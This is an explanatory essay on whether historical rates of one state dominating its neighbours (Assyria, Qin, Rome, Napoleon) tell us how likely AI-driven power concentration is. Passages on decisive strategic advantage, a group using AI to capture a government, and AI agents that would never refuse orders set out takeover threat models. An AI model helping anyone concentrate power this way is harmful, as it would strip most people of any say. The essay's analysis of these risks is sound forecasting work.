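# Do historical base rates of power concentration apply to advanced AI?

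## What would it mean for a historical base rate to apply to AI?

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in past cases of a given kind. It doesn't take into account what is particular to the new case. Political scientists have long studied one such outcome, the rise of a single state to dominance over the states around it. Some people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) now use that record because they think a state, a company or a small group with far better AI than everyone else might also come to dominate. How useful the record is depends on what they count and how closely the new case resembles the old ones.

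Those who expect no AI leader to dominate usually argue that technology spreads and that weaker parties join forces against the strongest. Kokotajlo (2019) argues against this view in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He paraphrases it as the claim that other projects will always be "only slightly less powerful" than the leader and that coalitions will cancel out its edge. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* applies similar reasoning to the United States and China, arguing that leads on AI tests change hands too often to give a durable advantage and that the technology is too diffuse and fast-moving for anyone to contain.

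The point about coalitions comes from balance-of-power theory. Kenneth Waltz, its best-known modern exponent, held that dominance provokes resistance in every age. Critics answer with cases from outside modern Europe. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects studies of the ancient Middle East, Rome, India, China and several other regions, and reports that one state repeatedly came to dominate. The editors allow that other states may have resisted in these cases and failed. Both sides accept that techniques spread, but they disagree about when this matters. Robert Gilpin, whose theory of world politics centres on dominance, thought that the spread of the leader's methods weakens it after its rise, while balance-of-power theorists expect the spread to prevent the rise.

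### Cases and systems

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley calculated prices for life annuities from the ages at which people had died in Breslau. Those deaths gave him his base rates, and the people of Breslau were his reference class, the set of past cases one counts. He didn't use London because so many of the people who died there had come from elsewhere. The choice of reference class can change an estimate greatly. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that military coups happen periodically around the world but almost never in mature democracies. The estimated risk of a coup in a mature democracy can therefore be very different depending on whether one counts all countries or only mature democracies.

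In a base rate for how often one state comes to dominate others, each case is a state system, meaning a group of states that must each take the others' behaviour into account. Assyria, Babylonia and their neighbours formed one in the early first millennium BCE. The boundaries of a system are seldom sharp. Tribes and distant kingdoms can enter it when a growing empire reaches their borders. A researcher who draws the boundary a little wider may find that a state that seemed to dominate the whole system was only the strongest of several powers.

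### Hegemony and unipolarity

Kaufman and colleagues define hegemony, following the political scientist Michael Doyle, as "effective control by one unit over the foreign policy of another". Rome's client kingdoms, for example, kept their own rulers but could not make war or alliances against Rome's wishes. Because the definition concerns pairs of states, a state can be hegemon over more or less of a system. It is the hegemon of the whole system when it controls the foreign policy of most of the other states. The threshold is "most" because requiring control over all of them would leave almost no cases to count. Even Rome never controlled the Parthian Empire or the Picts.

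Unipolarity concerns resources. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) uses the conventional definition of a pole as a state that has an especially large share of the resources states use to get their way and excels in all of them, including population, territory, economic output, military strength and competent institutions. A system with only one such state is unipolar. The paper's example is the United States after the Soviet collapse, which in 2006 accounted for roughly a quarter of world economic output and 46 percent of world military spending.

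Those resources did not give the United States control over other countries' foreign policy. In 1999 the French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said that France's entire foreign policy aimed at a world of several poles. In 2003 Turkey, a US ally, refused to let American troops cross its territory to invade Iraq. Ikenberry and colleagues point out that other powers could still contest American forces in or near their own homelands, especially where nuclear deterrence was credible. So a unipolar system need not be hegemonic, and we have to find out case by case how far the strongest state can use its resources to make others obey.

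Writers use "unipolar" in different senses. Samuel Huntington, in *The Lonely Superpower* (Foreign Affairs, 1999), described a unipolar system as one in which the United States "would be the hegemon". *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reserves the word for a future in which one nation uses its advantage to control the course of events, a stronger condition than hegemony. The choice of definition affects the base rate. Kaufman and colleagues define a balance as a system with two or more great powers, so a unipolar system in which nobody obeys the strongest state still counts against the theory they are testing. That is a fair test of the theory, but a reader who counted every such case as domination would overestimate how often domination occurs.

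### Responses to a rising power

Balancing means acting to check a potential hegemon. It is internal when a state builds up its own strength, as Britain did when it introduced an income tax in 1799 to pay for its war with France, and external when states ally, as Russia, Prussia, Austria and Britain did against Napoleon in 1813. Bandwagoning means siding with the rising power. Bavaria fought on Napoleon's side in 1805, and its ruler received territory and a crown. Emulation means copying the leader's technology, institutions or practices to compete with it, and Waltz treats it as a kind of internal balancing. Prussia, for example, rebuilt its army partly on the French model after Napoleon routed it in 1806.

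Kaufman and colleagues count a state as balancing only if it aims to check the power that might dominate the whole system. If it allies with that power against a hated neighbour, it is bandwagoning, whatever its government calls the policy. They are also wary of "soft balancing", a label some scholars gave to diplomatic resistance against the United States after the Cold War, and cite critics who see it as only ordinary friction. With a looser definition, one would find balancing nearly everywhere and learn little about whether it works.

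Diffusion is the spread of a capability from those who first have it to others, whether or not the others mean to compete. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but emigrants and smugglers carried the knowledge abroad. For AI, we have to specify what is spreading, because a country may obtain a capable model but lack the computing power to run it widely, or have both but find few practical uses for them.

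The last term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and means a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. There is no clear historical example. People sometimes propose the American monopoly on atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, but it is doubtful that a few bombs could have subdued the Soviet Union, and the United States did not try. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists capabilities that might produce such an advantage, including cyberattacks that could disable an opponent's means of retaliation. A count of hegemonies would leave out any state that had a decisive strategic advantage but did not use it, because hegemony means actual control rather than the ability to take it.

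### Three outcomes under one name

"Power concentration" covers at least three outcomes, and each has its own historical record. One state may dominate other states, as Rome did around the Mediterranean. A small group may seize its own state, as Napoleon and his fellow conspirators did in France in 1799. Or one company may dominate a market, as Standard Oil did in American oil refining. In rare cases a company may also rule territory, as the English East India Company did in much of India until 1858.

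Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines it as AI enabling "a single actor or small group of actors" to gain enough power to severely disempower most people, in an order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. This definition suits the paper's purpose of mapping dangers, but it makes historical cases harder to count. The actor might be a government, a faction or a firm, and the requirement of permanence excludes nearly every historical case, including Rome.

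A group can succeed in one of these respects and fail in the others. Napoleon took power in France in two days, but he could not secure control of Europe in the some fifteen years that followed. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about AI: a group that used AI to capture one government might still be a long way from making all the important decisions about the future. A forecast of the whole sequence has to multiply the probabilities of the steps, and the frequency of coups helps estimate only the first. To use invented figures, if a group had a one in ten chance of seizing a state, and that state, once seized, had a one in five chance of dominating the rest, the chance of both would be one in fifty.

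Companies raise a similar problem. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal observes that AI firms could set technical standards before governments do, or cut weaker states off from models and computing power in a dispute. He also describes how the Pentagon designated the AI developer Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two clashed over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A firm may have great leverage over a small foreign country but much less over its home government. Past monopolies are evidence about market share, but inferring power over states from market share requires further evidence.

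### When a past rate carries over

Four conditions have to hold before a rate from one set of cases tells us much about a new one.

1. The outcome in the past cases is the same as the outcome in the forecast.
2. The period of exposure, the time during which the outcome could occur, is comparable.
3. The causes that produced the outcome are still present.
4. There are enough cases, and they are independent of one another.

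Suppose a town council wants to know how likely a new riverside district is to flood in the next ten years, and the town's records show floods in 10 of the last 100 years. If the clerks recorded a flood whenever water reached the quay, but the council cares about water in people's living rooms, the records cover a different and more common event. If the clerks did mean living rooms, the rate is 10 percent for a single year and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, for ten years, provided that a flood in one year doesn't change the chance of a flood in the next. If engineers finished a dam upstream forty years ago, the first sixty years of records describe the river under different conditions. If the clerks had kept records for only ten years and noted one flood, the rate would still be 10 percent, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from below 1 percent to about 45 percent,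 compared with roughly 5 to 18 percent for the full century. Adding records from the next town downstream would provide less information than the same number of independent records, because the same high water floods both towns.

The first problem in applying a base rate to AI is that sources define the outcome differently. *Will there be an AI hegemon*, another LessWrong essay, defines a hegemon as an entity that no rival or coalition can effectively constrain. Doyle means control over other states' foreign policy, and Bostrom's term implies domination of the whole world. Assyria could dominate its regional system while most of humanity had never heard of it. A rate drawn from regional hegemonies therefore describes a smaller, and probably easier, achievement than the one in the more alarming AI forecasts.

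Exposure is harder still, because it is unclear whether to measure it in years or in technological change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do research could drive a century of technological progress in under ten years, while human deliberation and institutions would not speed up to match. If past systems had a 20 percent chance per century of falling under one state, again an invented figure, the chance over an ordinary decade would be about 2 percent. If exposure depends on technological change instead, and a decade contains a century's worth, the chance for that decade would be 20 percent. Neither measure fits everything, since diplomats would still need weeks to agree on an alliance that the technology had made urgent within days. *Will there be an AI hegemon* bases its case on this gap between the speed of technology and the speed of coordination.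 It argues that Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan all gained ground while their opponents were still coordinating, and lost once their expansion slowed. If that reading is right, a rate from slower centuries would be too low for a very fast transition.

Only some of the causes behind the historical pattern still hold. Each threatened state would still prefer that others do the resisting, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) assumes that governments still take alarm at a rival's rise and try to preserve their relative power. But Gilpin explained the growth of early empires partly by farmland. Wealth in agricultural societies came from territory, so conquest made the conqueror richer and the next conquest easier. That claim would need heavy qualification for a modern economy. Modern Europe escaped domination partly because powers from its margins, notably Russia and the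 United States, kept entering the contest, but today's system already covers the globe and has no such margins left. AI might also remove an old obstacle to concentrating power. *Extreme power concentration*, a map of research questions on LessWrong, notes that rulers have always needed soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could work slowly, and that AI agents might do neither.

Analogies from the history of technology need the same check. Computers in the 1970s were becoming smaller and more widely distributed, whereas *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that AI systems are growing larger and being concentrated in ever bigger data centres. Using the spread of the personal computer to forecast how widely AI will be distributed would mean relying on a cause that now works in the opposite direction.

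The number of independent cases is also small, because there have been few state systems and many of the ancient ones bordered on or grew out of one another. Successive decades within a system aren't independent either, since a state that dominated its neighbours in one decade very likely still did in the next. Kaufman and colleagues add that scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe, so modern Europe cannot confirm that the theory holds anywhere else. This is why they looked at Assyria and ancient China.

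## How often has one state come to dominate an international system?

The political scientist Jack Levy reviewed the many versions of balance-of-power theory and found that they share the claim that "hegemonies do not form in multistate systems", because the other leading states see the threat and act to check it. Kaufman and colleagues set out to test this claim. Waltz wrote instead that "hegemony leads to balance", and that it has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". If Levy's version is right, there should be no established hegemonies. Waltz's version allows a hegemony to form as long as a balance follows, but he gives no deadline, and every past empire eventually fell. Testing the theory therefore requires knowing how long dominant states lasted as well as how many there were.

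### Eight studies outside modern Europe

In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) examined eight cases spanning more than two thousand years, in places where scholars had never tested the theory's prediction systematically. They found no tendency towards balance. The case studies appear at length in a companion book edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth.

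The authors deliberately chose systems that most international relations specialists hardly know. They class a system as hierarchic if one state comes to dominate most of it politically and militarily. They also recognise degrees of hierarchy, from a loose hegemony over self-governing states to a single empire.

The table below lists the systems and periods that the chapters cover. The last column shows roughly how long each state's dominance lasted, based on conventional dates from general history.

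| System and period studied | Leading state | Approximate length of its dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, 900–600 BCE | Assyria | A century or so, ending in 612 BCE |
| Greece and Persia, fifth century BCE | Persia, which failed to conquer mainland Greece | Two centuries in the Near East |
| Mediterranean during the rise of Rome (two chapters) | Rome | Five to six centuries |
| India, about 600–232 BCE | Magadha, under the Maurya dynasty | Somewhat over a century |
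| China, up to 221 BCE | Qin | Fifteen years, after which the Han dynasty rebuilt the empire |
| The Americas, 1400–1800 CE | The Aztec alliance, in central Mexico | About ninety years |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 CE | China | About five centuries |

Domination was much weaker in some of these cases than in others. Qin abolished its rivals and governed their land through its own officials. Ming China received tribute from Korea and Vietnam but left their kings to rule, and it could not stop Japan from invading Korea in 1592. Under the strict definition of hegemony, which requires control over the foreign policy of most other states, the East Asian case might well not count.

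The periods covered also matter. The Indian chapter ends in 232 BCE, when the emperor Ashoka died, so it leaves out the centuries of division that followed the Maurya collapse. The Chinese chapter follows the warring states up to Qin's victory. Choosing periods this way is fine for refuting a universal law, which takes only one clear counterexample, but it is a serious problem for estimating a base rate. The town council in the earlier flood example would learn little about how often floods happen if its clerks had kept records only for the years around the famous ones.

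### How much of the theory survives

*The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2009) criticised the article in the journal that had published it, and *The Comedy of Errors?* was the original authors' reply. The book's introduction discusses some of the defences available to the theory's supporters.

One defence of balance-of-power theory is that ancient rulers had no concept of a balance of power, so their failure to maintain one is weak evidence about states that do have the concept. The historians Herbert Butterfield and Martin Wight held that the ancient world had no balance-of-power system because it lacked this concept. Waltz could not use this defence, because he claimed that the theory holds in all periods. There is also evidence against it. In *A Regional International System or an International Society of States?*, Aissaoui (2026) studied the diplomacy of the Near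 East in the late second millennium BCE, including the Amarna letters, an archive of correspondence among the great kings and their vassals from the mid-fourteenth century. He concludes that rulers of the time did pursue balancing strategies. This weakens the defence, but the case also gives the theory some support, since several great powers, including Egypt and the Hittites, coexisted in the region for centuries.

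Another defence restricts the theory to states that share land borders and have no strong power offshore. Kaufman and colleagues reply that most of the systems they studied were of this kind most of the time, so the evidence counts against the restricted version too.

A supporter of balance-of-power theory can also concede that one state came to dominate and still defend the theory's account of how states behave, since threatened states may have tried to balance and lost. The editors therefore check each case for attempts at balancing as well as for a balanced outcome. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of four books on the subject, similarly separates a theory of how states behave from a theory of how power ends up distributed. He finds strong evidence against the idea that balance is the "normal condition" of international politics. In a blog post about the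 review, Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), he allows that a weak version of the theory might survive, but only by detaching Waltz's mechanisms from his predictions about whole systems. That version is of little help in estimating a base rate of domination, because a state that balanced and was conquered anyway still counts as conquered.

### The failed bids in modern Europe

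Modern Europe looks like the opposite case. The usual list has six attempts to dominate the continent, by the Habsburgs Charles V and Philip II in the sixteenth century, then by Louis XIV, Napoleon, and Germany in each of the two world wars. None brought lasting dominance. The count is smaller if the Habsburg attempts or the two German wars are treated as one, and some historians doubt that Charles V or the Germany of 1914 wanted to dominate the continent at all.

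Whether Napoleon counts as having dominated Europe depends on how long dominance must last. By 1812 he ruled or controlled most of the continent west of Russia, and both Austria and Prussia had to supply troops for his invasion of Russia. If dominance means controlling the foreign policy of most other continental states, he arguably achieved it for a year or two, but the allies were in Paris by the spring of 1814.

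Europe's six failed bids for dominance can't be compared directly with the successes elsewhere, because the two counts use different units. Historians count bids in Europe but tend to count systems in the ancient world, where many bids could fail in a system before one succeeded. In China, several states had periods of ascendancy before Qin won. To use invented figures, if each bid had a one in six chance and a system had ten independent bids, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84 percent. So bids could usually fail even if most systems eventually came under one state. Europe may still have been different, and its six failures are evidence that success was not easy there, but they don't show whether a longer run of bids would have ended differently.

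### Three thousand years in snapshots

One way to avoid choosing only the dramatic periods is to examine a system at fixed intervals and record its structure each time. David Wilkinson, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has done this for several civilisations. He sorts each snapshot into one of seven configurations:

- nonpolarity, with many small states and no great power
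- multipolarity, with more than three great powers
- tripolarity, with three
- bipolarity, with two
- unipolarity without hegemony, with one great power that the others resist or ignore
- hegemony, with one great power whose supremacy the others accept, though they govern themselves
- empire, with one centralised state controlling the vast majority of the system's territory and people.

Wilkinson codes a state as a hegemon only when there is evidence beyond its king's boasts. He looks for signs that other states, especially former great powers, submitted to it, for example by paying tribute.

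Wilkinson, in *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC*, classifies the distribution of power in the Near East at 81 points, ten years apart. Multipolar and unipolar structures were the most common, and the most extreme forms did not occur. Egypt, the Hittites and Assyria each seemed at times about to take over the whole system, but none established an imperial order. Wilkinson finds that the classical European balance-of-power model fits the sequence of structures but not the behaviour that produced it.

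This support for balance-of-power theory is weaker than it looks because the series ends in 700 BCE, which Wilkinson calls an arbitrary stopping point. Within the next sixty years Assyria invaded Egypt and sacked the capital of Elam, and by 525 BCE Persia had conquered Babylonia and Egypt. Extending the series by two centuries would almost certainly bring in hegemonies or empires. Kaufman and Wohlforth's chapter on the same region covers 900 to 600 BCE and describes Assyria's rise to dominance. Both accounts can be accurate because they cover different periods.

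Wilkinson (1999), in *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850*, covers a much longer period, nearly three thousand years, at 25-year intervals. He finds no support for the idea that any one of multipolarity, hegemony or empire is the normal condition. The system passed through distinct epochs, each with its own stability. This result contradicts Waltz, but it is equally hard to reconcile with Robert Gilpin's view that one state unified every known civilisation in a recurrent pattern, or with a single frequency of domination that held throughout.

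The codings are also less certain than they may look in a list of dates. Much of what survives from the ancient Near East comes from conquerors such as Ramses II, who had good reason to exaggerate. Where there are gaps in the records, Wilkinson has to guess why. He usually takes a short gap to mean that a ruler was busy with affairs at home, and a long one to mean collapse. He stops counting Elam as a great power because of a gap of about 300 years, and that decision alone affects roughly thirty of the 81 snapshots.

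### One dynasty, eight data points

Treating snapshots as separate cases can count the same historical development many times. The first thirteen codings in the Chinese series cover the decline of the Zhou kings, who had overthrown the Shang dynasty and set up garrison states along the Yellow River.

| Snapshots (BCE) | Number | Wilkinson's coding | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1025 to 850 | 8 | Hegemony | Other states keep their own rulers under Zhou supremacy |
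| 825 to 775 | 3 | Unipolarity | After a coup by the nobles in 841, the Zhou lose their grip on their southern vassals |
| 750 | 1 | Nonpolarity | Invaders have captured the capital and killed the king in 771, leaving many small city-states |
| 725 | 1 | Multipolarity | Nine states count as great powers |

Eight of the thirteen snapshots (62 percent) are hegemonic. If we also counted unipolarity as domination, the figure would be 85 percent. But all eight hegemonic snapshots describe the same dynasty. If we counted each unbroken spell once, there would be one hegemony among four spells, or 25 percent. None of these figures represents the whole series, but they show that different ways of counting can yield very different rates for the same three centuries, even when the historical facts are agreed.

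The share of snapshots estimates how much of the time one state dominated the system. A count of spells is more useful for forecasting whether a new hegemony will form, because a long hegemony raises the share of snapshots without adding any new instances of a state rising to power. But the count alone doesn't give the chance of a hegemony forming in a particular century. For that we would also need to know how many years the system spent without a hegemon and how many times one arose in those years.

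Sampling at fixed intervals can miss short hegemonies. A series taken every 25 years from 1025 BCE includes 225 and 200 BCE, but Qin completed its conquest of China in 221 and its dynasty had collapsed by 206. Similarly, a European series taken in 1800 and 1825 would miss the peak of Napoleon's power, while one taken every ten years would capture it in 1810.

The eight case studies have a milder version of this problem. Two of them concern Rome, so they cover only seven systems. Wilkinson would combine some of these, because he treats Assyria, Persia and Rome as parts of one continuous system that began when the Egyptian and Mesopotamian networks merged around 1500 BCE. The chapters on the warring states and on Ming and Qing China both concern what he calls the Far Eastern system. That leaves India, the Americas and two long Eurasian histories in which earlier empires shaped later ones, so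 the episodes within each history aren't independent trials. For instance, Persia took over lands that Assyria and Babylon had already ruled as empires, and the Han took over the state that Qin had built.

### Where the system ends

Every count also depends on where researchers draw the boundaries of a system. Wilkinson puts states in the same system if they regularly fight, ally and negotiate with one another. In early China, this placed the Yellow River states in one system and the Yangtze basin, where the kingdom of Chu was probably hegemon, in another. When the two systems merged in the eighth century BCE, Chu became one great power among several, although it had lost no territory and was expanding northwards and conquering some of its new neighbours. A researcher would therefore record a shift from hegemony to rivalry because the system had grown.

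The same thing happened on a larger scale when Egypt and Mesopotamia became one system. A pharaoh who held the whole Nile valley might dominate a system limited to that valley, but he was one great king among several in a system that included the Hittites and Babylonians.

Historians of China after the fall of the Zhou capital often call the leaders of the northern alliance "hegemons". These leaders could summon meetings and arbitrate disputes, but Wilkinson points out that none of them achieved hegemony over the whole system, since Chu remained outside the alliance and hostile. Someone who built a data set by searching for the word would therefore include several cases that were not hegemonies in the sense used here.

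### Hegemons without conquest

Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025), in *U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective*, argue that most complex systems of states, including the modern one, went through periods in which one state rose above the others, peaked and declined. They list the modern hegemons as an alliance of Genoa and Portugal in the fifteenth century, the Dutch in the seventeenth, Britain in the nineteenth and the United States in the twentieth and twenty-first.

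The same centuries contain either four hegemonies or none, depending on the definition. For Chase-Dunn and Zhai, a hegemon leads the world economy and shapes the behaviour of other powerful states, without necessarily conquering them or controlling their foreign policy. For example, a French army overran much of the Dutch Republic in 1672, during the century of Dutch leadership, and Britain at its height did not prevent Prussia from uniting Germany. The six failed bids in Europe were attempts to conquer or subjugate the continent, and Britain helped to defeat most of them. Their failure is consistent with Europe having had a succession of leaders.

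Chase-Dunn and Zhai date the peak of American power to the end of the Second World War, when the other great powers had been devastated. They reproduce a projection by the Pardee Center for International Futures, at the University of Denver, in which China overtakes the United States on a composite index of power in 2040. Scholars disagree about whether the system is still unipolar. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth (a co-author of the 2007 study) argued in 2023 that the United States remains far more powerful than every country except China, and safely ahead of China too. A reply on the Cato Institute's website accepts that the United States is the strongest state but argues that unipolarity has ended. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, an article on war in systems with three great powers, lists China, Russia and the United States as today's great powers. These writers disagree even though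 they have budgets, censuses and satellite photographs to work from, so codings of the Bronze Age are unlikely to be more reliable.

### How long dominance lasted, and how far it reached

The hegemonies in the first table lasted from fifteen years to more than five centuries. Rein Taagepera measured the territory of large empires from historical atlases, and Chase-Dunn and Zhai report from his work that empires that rose quickly usually did not last long. Qin and Napoleon's empire fit this pattern, as does Rome, which expanded slowly and lasted much longer.

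A balance of power did not always follow the end of a hegemony. Assyria's fall opened the way for Babylon and then Persia, and the Han replaced the Qin after only a few years of civil war. The Zhou collapse better fits Waltz's claim that hegemony leads to balance, since China then remained divided among competing states for five centuries. A test of that claim should count an empire's fall as support only if several powers of comparable weight replaced it, and preferably only if they helped bring it down. An alliance led by frontier peoples took the Zhou capital, so even in that case the role of balancing is debatable.

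All these hegemonies were regional. Taagepera estimates that the Akkadian Empire, which Sargon founded in Mesopotamia in the twenty-fourth century BCE, covered 0.8 million square kilometres. The Mongol Empire reached 24 million and the British Empire 35.5 million, only about a quarter of the world's land.

For most of history, there was no global system to dominate. Wilkinson lists eighteen separate systems. The one centred on the Near East, and later on Europe, eventually absorbed nearly all the others. The Far Eastern system joined it between the start of the First Opium War in 1839 and the First World War. Parts of East Africa joined only in the late nineteenth century. A single worldwide system is therefore little more than a hundred years old. In that time no state has controlled the foreign policy of most of the others, although the United States after 1991 probably had a larger lead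 in military power than any earlier state in that system. The historical record for domination of the whole world thus consists of one system with no hegemony, over a period shorter than the Zhou kings' hegemony in northern China.

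## Why did balancing fail in some systems and succeed in others?

Until about 257 BCE, the six states that Qin later conquered were stronger together than Qin. They had been losing land to it for decades, and some of their diplomats had argued for an alliance against it since the 330s. Qin still conquered them all, the last in 221. Napoleon's opponents had also squabbled and changed sides for years, but they combined in 1813 and entered Paris within a year. These two cases support Nexon's recommendation that scholars try to explain balancing instead of assuming it will happen.

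The political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) directly compares systems where balancing failed with systems where it succeeded. Hui starts from two obstacles that any would-be hegemon faces. Other states may combine against it, and each conquest tends to be harder than the last, because armies weaken as they move away from home and conquered people need garrisons and governors. A ruler can overcome both by dividing opponents, by deceit and brutality, and by "self-strengthening reforms", which let a government draw more soldiers and taxes from its own population. Hui thinks the reforms matter most, and that the outcome depends on what both the would-be hegemon and its opponents do.

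### Why threatened states fail to stop a rising one

If other states defeat the rising power, a threatened state is safe whether or not it helped. Suppose that six states face such a power, that each would lose 100 units of wealth if the rising power won, and that each state that joins the war pays 20 units and lowers the rising power's chance of winning by ten percentage points. Joining would save a state 10 units on average but cost it 20, so each state stays out. Yet if all six joined, each would pay 20 and save 60 on average. This collective action problem is easier to solve when one of the states is very strong. A state whose army alone lowered the rising power's chance of winning by 40 points would gain by fighting whatever the others did.

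Kaufman and colleagues draw similar expectations from the theoretical literature. Strong states should resist more often than weak ones, and neighbours more often than distant states, since neighbours can fight on their own ground and are likely to be attacked next. But a neighbour facing overwhelming force may prefer a mild hegemony to destruction, and distant states may join the winning side for a share of the land.

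States may also be unsure which power to oppose. When several powers are expanding, a coalition against one can help another expand. A state may reasonably ally with a strong but distant power against a weaker neighbor, then find that it has helped the stronger power remove its main rival.

The rising power can make this worse by offering one opponent peace while it attacks another, or by paying a minister to have a good general dismissed. A threatened government has to weigh a definite gain now against its share of a joint defence that may collapse anyway.

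A state that can't find allies could still copy the leader's methods, but reforms that give a ruler more soldiers and revenue usually take power or income from nobles and officeholders, who resist them. Rulers often choose quicker ways to raise an army, such as borrowing money, selling public offices and hiring mercenaries. Hui calls these "self-weakening expedients" because they pay for this year's campaign with revenue that the state will need later. The states with the strongest reason to reform are those that have already lost land and men, which leaves them least able to do it.

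Gilpin's point that one conquest can make the next easier holds only if the conqueror gains more strength than it uses up. For example, a state with a strength of 100 might conquer a neighbour with a strength of 50 and use up 20 holding the territory. If its officials can extract 60 percent of the neighbour's strength, it gains 30 and ends at 110. If they can extract only 20 percent, it gains 10 and ends at 90, weaker than before the conquest. How much they can extract depends largely on administration, including roads, records and officials who obey orders from far away.

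### Qin and the six states

Qin was a weak state for most of its history, and between 419 and 385 BCE it lost a large strategic territory to its neighbour Wei. It began its reforms in 356, borrowing most of them from earlier programmes, especially Wei's, but applying them more thoroughly. It removed the nobility from government and set up a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages, through which the court could reach individual households. It gave land to all registered men and taxed nearly everything they produced above subsistence. It also conscripted them, rewarding victory with land and honours and punishing desertion with torture or death.

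Hui counted the wars in this system that involved at least one great power. From 656 to 357 BCE, Qin started 11 of 161 (7 percent), or about one every 27 years. From 356 to 221 BCE, it started 51 of 95 (54 percent), or more than one every three years. It won 47 of those 51.

Other states responded to those 51 wars with only eight alliances. Qin defeated or broke up five of them. The other three beat Qin, but not badly enough to stop its rise. The diplomat Zhang Yi told Qin's king not to worry much about the six states' alliances, since "even blood brothers fight over money". The six states were also attacking one another during this time, in 27 of the 95 wars.

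The Chinese states could balance when the threat was clearer. Qi Haixia's *Balancing in Ancient China* contrasts their failure against Qin with their success against two earlier great powers, Wei and Qi. When Wei attacked Zhao in the 350s BC and Han in the 340s, the state of Qi intervened and defeated Wei both times. Qi then became the strongest state, and Qin caught up with it only in 288. Four years later, an alliance encouraged by Qin crushed Qi. The alliance balanced effectively against Qi, but it also removed one of the few states that might have held Qin back. By then Han and Wei had lost their best troops, and in 279 Qin took the western half of Chu.

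Qin became the unmistakable threat in 284, and by about 257 it held roughly half the territory in the system and outweighed all six opponents combined. Those six states had less than thirty years to recognise the danger and act on it. Zhao, the strongest of them, spent part of that time on its own conquests, and in 279 it agreed to a peace so that Qin could attack Chu without worrying about its rear. When Qin turned on Zhao in 262, Zhao's army held out for two years, until Qin bribed officials to have its commander dismissed. Zhao then suffered a crushing defeat. Qin also killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that their states could not recover.

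In 312 BCE Qin promised Chu 600 li of land (a li is about half a kilometre) if it left its alliance with Qi. Chu left, but Qin handed over only six li. The furious king of Chu attacked Qin twice without allies and lost both times.

The outcome may not have been settled even after 257. In 247, an alliance under a single commander, a general from Wei, drove Qin back to the Yellow River. Qin paid officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king removed him, and the alliance dissolved. Hui considers unification more or less inevitable only from that point. If so, the causes made Qin's victory possible, and probably likely, but the king's suspicion of his general also contributed.

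### How Greek rivalries helped Rome

In the book by Kaufman and colleagues, Arthur Eckstein's chapter on Rome covers rivalries among the Greek states and the Mediterranean crisis of about 201–200 BCE, and Daniel Deudney's covers the Roman constitution. The general history of the period shows how balancing against one power can help another.

After a child inherited the throne of Egypt, Philip V of Macedon and Antiochus III of the Seleucid Empire reportedly agreed to divide his possessions. Pergamum and Rhodes, two smaller states in and near Asia Minor, fought Philip and asked Rome for help in 201 BC. They were balancing against the closest threat. Rome was further away and seemed to want little in Greece. It defeated Philip in 197 and had withdrawn its army by 194.

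When the Seleucid king Antiochus crossed into Greece in 192 BC, invited by former allies of Rome, he found few supporters. Pergamum, Rhodes and the Achaean League, a federation of Greek cities, took Rome's side. So did Philip, whom Rome had beaten five years earlier and who now had a chance to win its favour. After the victory Rome gave much of Antiochus's land in Asia Minor to Pergamum and Rhodes. Philip's son Perseus fought Rome from 171 to 168 with hardly any allies and lost his kingdom. Also in 168, a later Seleucid king obeyed a Roman envoy's order to leave Egypt.

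According to the historian Polybius, a speaker at a peace conference in 217 BC warned the Greeks that the war between Rome and Carthage was like clouds gathering in the west, and urged them to stop fighting each other. But Philip V of Macedon already threatened his neighbours, while Roman rule over Greece was only a possibility.

Rome was also much better than its rivals at turning conquests into military strength. Its Italian allies owed it soldiers instead of tribute, and some of them received citizenship. Polybius reported that Rome could call on more than 700,000 infantry and 70,000 cavalry in 225 BC. He was probably counting men fit to serve, not soldiers in the field, but numbers this large help explain how Rome could lose perhaps 50,000 men at Cannae in 216 and continue the war. A Hellenistic king who lost one major battle usually had to ask for terms.

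Deudney argues that small republics could make up for their size by joining in stable confederations and pooling their strength, which he calls "co-binding". The Achaean League did this in southern Greece, but it remained far smaller than Rome's network in Italy. Members that kept their independence in such leagues could still leave the fighting to one another.

### Assyria's piecemeal opponents

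Assyria first met effective resistance in 853 BCE, when an alliance of about a dozen rulers fought its army at Qarqar in Syria. The kings of Damascus and Hamath led the alliance, which included Ahab of Israel. The Assyrian king claimed a victory, but he had to fight the alliance three more times in the next eight years. The alliance broke up after the king of Damascus died. Damascus then fought on alone, and by 841 Israel was paying tribute to Assyria.

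Assyria's own governors did more to stop it during the following century, when several became nearly independent. King Tiglath-Pileser III, who took the throne in 745 BCE, reversed this. Historians generally credit him with breaking up the large provinces and replacing many client kings with governors who answered to him. Assyria also moved conquered populations across the empire, which supplied labour and made revolt harder. These changes were self-strengthening reforms in Hui's sense.

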